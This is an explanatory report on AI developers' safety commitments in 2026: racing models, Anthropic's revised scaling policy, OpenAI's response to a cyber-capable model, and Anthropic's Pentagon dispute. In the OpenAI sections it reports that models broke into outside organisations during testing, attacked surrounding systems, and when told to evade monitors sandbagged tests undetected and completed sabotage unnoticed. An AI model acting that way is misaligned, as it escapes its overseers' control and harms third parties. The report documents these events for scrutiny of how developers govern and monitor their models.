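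A more realistic model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), also contains both kinds of race. Two firms can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that ends their profits. When both firms race, each firm's progress cancels out much of what the other gains from its own, so a fairly modest risk is enough to make both prefer a joint slowdown. A firm that slows down alone gives up the whole gain from its own progress while its rival continues, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the risk is higher.

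Those two levels of risk divide the model into three regions. Below the lower level, firms cannot sustain a slowdown. Above the upper level, endless racing is no longer stable. In between, both racing and slowing down together are stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If firms can hide their internal models for a while, a joint slowdown in this middle region remains stable only if that period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten it, which would help with the joint pacing that AI executives proposed in 2026.

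However, faster detection can sometimes make firms less willing to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines firms that can stop permanently but suspect that their rival never will. If news of a stop arrives quickly, a firm loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first. With a middling level of trust, better transparency can therefore break up an arrangement in which both firms would have stopped together. If transparency improves further, news can arrive fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

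Some researchers doubt that fear of disaster will restrain developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to AGI, argues that competitors may race however large the shared catastrophe would be. This is plausible if a company thinks its rival will go ahead regardless, because holding back then gives up the prize without removing much of the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) present a model in which firms in a sufficiently large market race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. *Against racing to AGI*, another 2025 paper, objects to the prisoner's dilemma argument because racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a developer that accounts for this effect may find that racing is against its own interest.

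### Evidence that would tell the two games apart

Executives' stated preferences are poor evidence of whether AI developers face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but warned that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both answers fit a stag hunt, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone prefers a joint pause to a joint race but would cheat if the others paused.

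Experiments have a similar limitation. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose in each round between safe progress of 1 step and unsafe progress of 1.5. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Each game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

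The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In the fullest analysis, which covered 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned the analyses behind these last two findings in advance, and volunteers playing for small stakes may behave quite differently from companies.

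If people do copy their rivals, they are not playing as the one-round prisoner's dilemma predicts, because in that game cheating is best whatever the rival does. But in a repeated dilemma, the threat of retaliation leads players to copy each other, so copying cannot show that they would rather be careful.

A company's behavior would be more useful evidence when it has good reason to believe its rivals are being careful and they cannot see whether it is being careful too. It would still keep its promise in a stag hunt, but would break it in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI apparently failed to give its safety researchers the computing power it had promised, which rivals could not easily see. But this breach is weak evidence about which game the companies are in, because no rival had made a matching promise. An auditor with access to several companies at once could make a better comparison by checking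 whether each one does as much safety testing on models that only its own staff use as on those it releases.

Evidence about payoffs would help too. If a developer that delays a model by three months permanently loses customers, T is probably well above R. If customers come back when the model is released, the temptation is much smaller. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not be much of an advantage, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. For ordinary products, sales records from before and after a delayed release could help to establish whether customers come back. Such records would be much less useful for judging a system that its developer uses to speed up its own research, because a three-month lead there might keep growing.

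## How Anthropic's commitment to pause was made, qualified and dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models whenever its safeguards fell behind them. After three smaller revisions, each of which loosened something, it dropped the promise in February 2026, mainly because it had come to think that if one company paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead.

### A pause with one exception

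The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had not yet been able to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

The promise to pause followed from this scheme. Its central sentence, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, commits Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips" its capacity to follow the safety rules for the relevant level.

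The exception was narrow. According to GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to prevent it. The exception did not apply if a rival was merely careless or ahead.

### Rivals become an excuse

Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research but made the policy more flexible. Instead of fixing its tests in advance, Anthropic now required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. The new version also extended the longest permitted gap between full evaluations from three months to six.

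Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. One round of evaluations was three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. It responded to the late evaluation partly by moving the deadline.

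The more important change was a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to a danger that already existed. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

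The 2023 exception let Anthropic loosen its rules to help stop a catastrophe, while the 2024 clause let it do so if a competitor had already made the world more dangerous, which could happen in an ordinary commercial race. GovAI concludes that all of Anthropic's commitments had become conditional in principle.

### Two thresholds come close

With version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it reached the level below. Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, and Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

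Previously, the only insiders the ASL-3 security standard didn't cover were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic therefore no longer had to be able to stop a technically skilled employee from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unfiltered model to make weapons, and that a trick that defeated the filters was more likely to cause this than a theft.

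This argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it weaker evidence that the standard was constraining the company. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people had believed the company was aiming to stop even skilled employees with authorised access. He considers that aim unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. If the old wording did require stopping such employees, Anthropic would have had to delay its model or break its policy. Instead, it amended a footnote and called the revision minor.

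Anthropic came close to a second threshold in early 2026. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the policy required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

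### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Element | Example | If Anthropic falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral commitment | Maintain ASL-3 protections or better | It has broken a commitment |
| Industry-wide recommendation | Protect model weights even from well-resourced attackers | It has broken nothing, unless a promise about competitors applies |
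| Public goal | Launch unconventional research projects on security | It reports the failure |
| Risk Report | Publish an assessment of overall risk every three to six months | It has broken a commitment if it does not publish, but it may publish a report of high risk and carry on |

The unilateral commitments are modest. The one on chemical and biological weapons mostly continues existing safeguards. If models become able to sabotage Anthropic's safety work, the company promises to describe their abilities and its monitoring. GovAI points out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections but reversed the default for future ones. Version 2 began with strict requirements that the company could relax if rivals were lax, whereas version 3 begins with weaker ones that it tightens if rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead.

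Risk Reports are the most substantial addition. They cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, including any that carry out large-scale research autonomously. In each report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make Anthropic's own contribution look small.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve these reports. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. The argument in the old footnote thus became a standard ground for going ahead, with its own approval procedure. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that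 could double the pace of AI progress, and omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

GovAI would have liked more firm promises, such as a minimum budget for the public goals or a board vote before Anthropic releases any model above a certain capability level. Without them, Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

### Three promises that depend on competitors

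An appendix to version 3.0 contains what remains of the commitment to delay. Anthropic makes three promises, each tied to a scenario about its competitors.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises | What it must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | That it has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will |
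| Competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that the risk is contained |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is much better and would cost Anthropic about the same or less |

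Anthropic decides whether each scenario applies, and the appendix names no outside judge. The company concedes that it will often lack the relevant information and have to use its best judgement.

Most of the evidence for the first scenario is inside other companies. To be sure that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic would need to know about models its competitors have not announced. It also has a commercial reason to doubt its lead, because believing in the lead would oblige it to slow down. Even if the scenario applies, the delay can last only as long as the lead. With a rival four months behind, Anthropic could resume within about four months whether or not its safeguards were ready. The promise still has some value, because it applies when Anthropic has the least to lose by being cautious.

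One careless competitor is enough to rule out the second scenario. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 review, xAI's framework earned a D and DeepSeek had none, so Anthropic would be free of the promise if it expected either company to build a highly capable model soon. The condition is also somewhat circular, because if every developer adopted it, each could wait for the others to make a strong safety argument first. One developer would have to go first without being obliged to, and the others would need a way to check its argument, perhaps with help from an evaluator that has access to several companies.

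The third scenario is the easiest to establish, because it concerns one safeguard at one company, which may have published the details. It also requires the least. GovAI welcomes it as support for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's best practices.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has said that the company is "committed to doing as well or better" if all its competitors are transparently acting responsibly. Mowshowitz replies that "reality does not grade on a curve". He expects Anthropic to do better than its least responsible major rival because its leaders will choose to, not because of the appendix.

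### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says in version 3.0 that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

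Anthropic's other reasons come from experience with the old policy, whose thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade them.

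Governments had also moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for the next levels looked impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which judged that meeting RAND's highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

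Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next major thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protections the old promise required ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so much that the effect would be similar. People at the company therefore had an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold. He says the rewrite was a response to design flaws like this one, not to any sudden increase in danger.

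He also doubts that a pause by one company would alert the world. If the evidence of danger is ambiguous, outsiders may think the company is raising a false alarm and respond more slowly next time. He does not rule out that pausing alone as a warning could someday be the best option, but he does not want Anthropic bound to it in advance.

GovAI, by contrast, argues that a company that gave up revenue to pause would show that it believed its own warnings, which might prompt governments to address the collective action problem. It thinks a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies the release would probably get a weaker reaction. Both predictions are plausible, and no frontier developer had tried a long pause that could test them.

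Anthropic can also influence the political climate it cites as a reason for the change. One critic whom Mowshowitz quotes objects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent years disparaging the idea of a pause. GovAI argues more mildly that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei has since moved in that direction with his legislative proposals of November 2026.

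Karnofsky's view also conflicts with the policy he helped to write. Version 3.0 presents the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, but he writes that he does not think of the race to powerful AI "as a coordination problem". In the game-theoretic model, conditional promises are useful when rivals would respond to them. If he is right that the rest of the industry would not slow down regardless, the second scenario in the appendix will rarely apply.

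### How binding the pause ever was

Karnofsky says that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal of responsible scaling policies. METR's original 2023 description of these policies included an escape clause for developers whose rivals rushed ahead, and Anthropic could always revise its own policy. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a commitment it could not back out of, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

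Others got that impression directly from the company's staff. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, writes in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. An Anthropic employee titled an early post *RSPs are pauses done right*. When a critic complained that the policy left unclear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

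In 2026 Hubinger defended that answer, arguing that he had said where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka considers this a misuse of the word "commitment", because the condition that mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, concedes that much of the first version and many staff statements made the promise sound far more ironclad than it was, and says that this "merits criticism". He also recalls that staff were discussing something like version 3 as early as January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it.

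Version 1.0 stated a commitment to pause, and Anthropic kept the right to amend it. The two sides mostly agree on this, but disagree about whether outsiders could reasonably rely on the commitment. Some apparently did, since critics say that people chose jobs partly because of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, adds that Anthropic's staff used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas replies that the aim was to make such regulation more likely by showing that the commitments worked.

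Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, and advises readers to treat its new promises as statements of intent. But he does not think the company should have paused merely because it had said it would, and he credits it with announcing the change before it had to act on the promise. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable.

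GovAI reaches a milder version of the same judgement by comparing three choices. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. GovAI prefers the third, partly because the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. GovAI's researchers had already thought a pause unlikely.

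### Whether others would follow

Many other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy. GovAI feared they would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like Risk Reports. Mowshowitz expected the change to encourage developers who wanted to go ahead regardless of the danger.

Anthropic's rivals did weaken their promises, as the Future of Life Institute found that July, but the order of events does not show that version 3.0 was the cause. OpenAI added its clause about rivals' high-risk releases in April 2025, ten months before version 3.0 and six months after Anthropic's footnote. Any influence may therefore have begun with the footnote, which drew much less attention than version 3.0.

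Chris Painter of METR worries about losing the old policy's thresholds, because crossing one could have halted development and drawn attention to the danger. Without them, he fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

### Reaching the threshold in November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix did not require it. This describes an attitude, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

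Version 3.1 also defined the threshold for automated AI research more clearly. A company can reach it by having models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other way is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. If effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

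*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares. The first, on 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November Anthropic added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress as well as its expectations. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, "though this assessment is uncertain".

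An expectation can give earlier warning than a measurement, because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is done. But an expectation is harder to check. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means or how fast it expects progress to become, and Anthropic had redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

The policy did not require a pause at this point. It called for the company to:

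- carry out ambitious research on security;
- log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from its own staff and models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically;
- become better at finding ways past its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- report on all of this, subject to external review.

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. In October it counted the goal of outdoing its paid outsiders as complete, after comparing an automated system's results with theirs over nearly five months. That comparison covered its filters for biological weapons, but the policy refers to its safeguards in general.

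The determination also triggered the appendix, because version 3.1 defines a highly capable model as one that crosses this threshold. Anthropic would then have to delay if it had clear evidence of a lead, but it seems unlikely to conclude that it does. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company told investors it would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

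Under version 2.2, a similar finding could have placed a much heavier burden on Anthropic. Karnofsky says people generally understood the corresponding threshold to require protection against state-backed thieves, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without something like a pause. But the old threshold applied to what a particular model could do, so Anthropic might have argued that the model had not yet reached it.

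This gives some support to the claim that thresholds with heavy consequences discourage honesty, since Anthropic declared one with lighter consequences met before any single model had clearly crossed it. But the company had other reasons to be candid. Securities law penalises misleading omissions, and five days earlier METR had published its view that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

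After the announcement, Anthropic said that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. In its 2 November filing, Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible, and was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026). When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still the latest. The company has set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

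In the month of the determination, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The policy left it free to pause. The pause does not by itself slow the company's own use of its models. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for a long time at significant cost to itself.

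## Commitments tested by a safety emergency and by a government

Anthropic had promised to pause, but it rewrote the promise before having to act on it. Two other commitments were still much as the companies had written them when they were tested in 2026. OpenAI's framework contained a rule for models with extreme hacking skill, and in August the company seemed to have built such a model. Anthropic barred customers from using its models for two military purposes, and in February the Pentagon demanded that it lift those restrictions.

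### The rule OpenAI had set itself

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one rated Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

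Read literally, the rule requires OpenAI only to specify the standard before it resumes development. OpenAI had not yet specified that standard when it wrote the rule. A separate passage also requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development. OpenAI's leaders decide whether they do, with advice from the internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee.

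In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. This prediction turned out to be wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress, and two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra under the old definition.

### An accident before the threshold

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to ABC7 New York's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). Astra was not involved. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a High rating in cybersecurity.

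For a model with that rating, the framework already required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in any "large-scale internal deployment". It is unclear whether an evaluation counts as a deployment. OpenAI had already warned in the 2025 text that a model able to get past technical restraints could undermine the company's control over every other risk.

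Such tests are risky because evaluators need a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so they remove some protections while probing its most dangerous abilities. In September, OpenAI said that tests it ran after the July incident indicated that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but was not using them in its own laboratory.

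OpenAI had also received a warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, citing the company's own technical account, that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI has since made pausing the default. Under the procedure it described in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Before the accident, this kind of monitoring concentrated on the work OpenAI considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

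### What OpenAI stopped

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| 18 August | Announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold | It wanted more evidence of alignment first |
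| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests of the model and its safeguards |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | The same judgement |

The two-week pause was a response to the break-in. The framework did not require it, because OpenAI had not yet concluded that any of its models might be Critical.

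OpenAI's response to the threshold was narrower: it paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). As of 18 August, many tasks still had to be moved to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving its safety research first.

Whether this satisfied the rule to "halt further development" depends on how one reads the rule. OpenAI could argue that the rule did not yet apply, since it had only failed to rule out a Critical rating. It could also argue that it specified the necessary controls on the day it announced the problem, so any halt ended immediately. Both readings are defensible, but under either one the framework's strictest rule required very little. A reader of the 2025 text might reasonably have expected all development of Astra to stop until OpenAI had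 a written standard. On 7 August, OpenAI listed types of protection, such as isolated test environments and encryption of the model's weights, but did not say how strong each must be, so an outsider cannot tell when, or whether, it had specified a Critical standard.

The slowdown was still a sacrifice. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release was delayed by "a certain number of weeks", first because of the pause after the break-in and then because the company spent extra time on safety.

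The new monitoring continuously uses extra computing. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine its reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the computing that monitored models use to do their work. The overhead is a smaller share of the company's total computing, which also includes the computing that updates models during training.

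### Nobody else paused

OpenAI's rivals did not follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's position was that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. That was hard to accept at face value because three of Anthropic's own models had broken into outside organisations during testing a few days after OpenAI's accident (Muncaster, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, 2026).

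OpenAI therefore slowed down without any assurance that its competitors would, which is not the rational choice in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. It may have done so because the delay was short, because another break-in would have been very damaging, or because regulators were watching. The episode is evidence that a leading developer will accept a delay of a few weeks on its own, but it provides little evidence about whether one would accept a delay of six months.

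OpenAI could also have cited the framework's clause on rivals with weaker safeguards as an excuse, but it did not. The clause still requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival and to publish information supporting that claim. Nick Mo, who runs a security company, told Muncaster that models anyone can download already had abilities similar to Astra's, and that limiting legitimate customers' access only made defence harder. If he was right, OpenAI had the beginnings of a case for relaxing its rules, but its announcements in August and September do not make that case.

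### How OpenAI justified the release

When OpenAI paused its largest run, it said it would use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. Ten days later it restarted the large run and said the new requirements were in place, but it did not report what the smaller runs had found. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The evidence for the Critical rating is much more detailed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), company experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without hints. After 29 hours, it had produced a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, it had one that worked on the official release. A working attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

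An outside firm, Irregular, was less emphatic. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest set, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven most difficult challenges. OpenAI could have cited these results to argue against the Critical rating but did not.

OpenAI's case for the safeguards combined several layers of protection:

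- Astra refused 91.5 per cent of hacking requests designed to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model itself, before any of the other filters.
- In a test modelled on the July accident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of attempts when its usual safeguards were off. Astra never did.
- Four private firms looked for ways around the safeguards and found none serious enough to count. OpenAI's own automated search did find some, which the company then fixed.
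- Only vetted security specialists could use Astra's more advanced hacking skills.

The second result needs some caution, because a developer that trains a model with a particular accident in mind may teach it to avoid that accident and little else. On 9 September, six days after customers began using Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how the test related to Astra's training. It added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

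A more serious problem is that OpenAI had made the monitoring of reasoning a central safeguard just as its new model, Astra, became better at evading it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed.

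OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is somewhat reassuring about the model's ordinary behaviour, but it offers little reassurance about cases where the model behaves worse than its developer believes, which monitoring is meant to catch.

The Safety Advisory Group recommended the release, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. Outside firms supplied evidence, but the release did not require their approval. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after the first warning about it and two days after the public learned of its Critical rating. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Muncaster that AI developers had repeatedly shown that outsiders "cannot simply assume they're going to do the right thing on their own".

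Strand's complaint is more justified for the months before August than for August itself. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it said so within a day, slowed some of the work and published results that reflected badly on its own safeguards. But much of the protection it then put in place had been needed earlier for its internal testing. The California lawsuit over the break-in may establish whether OpenAI had also promised that protection earlier.

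### The uses that Anthropic refused

The pressure on Anthropic came from a customer, the Pentagon, with which it signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion that Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Anthropic's commitment had therefore narrowed before the government tested it. The prohibitions were contract terms, which gave them more legal force than a statement on a company's website.

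In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Anthropic's Claude models in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". The department could instead have ended the contract and bought from someone else. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also bars contractors from using the models on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk. CGTN (2026) reports that no American company had publicly received the label before.

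The direct damage was smaller than it first appeared. Government lawyers accepted in court that one of the two legal designations behind the label did not stop contractors from using Claude in their other work. That designation even let them use a general licence to write software for a military system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Harm to Anthropic's reputation is harder to measure, because a cautious contractor may drop a supplier that the government has called a risk even if the law does not require it.

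### Who should decide what is allowed

The government's case rests on democratic accountability. Congress and the president answer to voters, and they decide which weapons and kinds of surveillance are legal. If a supplier can add its own limits, unelected executives gain a partial veto over military operations, and another company could use the same power for worse reasons. CGTN quotes Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, as saying that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

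There is also a practical argument. According to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the central point is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will work, and may not have time to argue over whether a mission counts as autonomous warfare.

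Anthropic's lawyers replied that a customer who dislikes a product's terms can decline to buy it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports their argument that Hegseth had a legal duty to try less intrusive measures before using a label that the government typically reserves for companies from hostile countries. Elected officials can decide what the military may do without also having the right to make a particular company help, though the government's argument conflates the two. If a company refuses to sell, the military can still do anything lawful with another supplier's model.

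But declining to buy would not have solved the whole problem, because Claude was already part of systems that the department and its contractors used. Anthropic's terms could have affected operations even without a new contract. This justifies removing the product, but it is a weaker justification for a label that implies the supplier is dangerous.

"Lawful" may also be a less protective standard than it sounds. A use is lawful unless some law forbids it, and most surveillance law predates models that can read and connect the records of millions of people. If Congress set explicit limits on such surveillance and on autonomous weapons, the government's argument would be much stronger, and Anthropic would have less need for its own limits.

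### One label struck down, the other upheld

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to bring two cases because the department had used two statutes. The two cases led to opposite rulings.

| | Designation under section 3252 | Designation under section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
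| Main ruling | August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic said it was considering further review |

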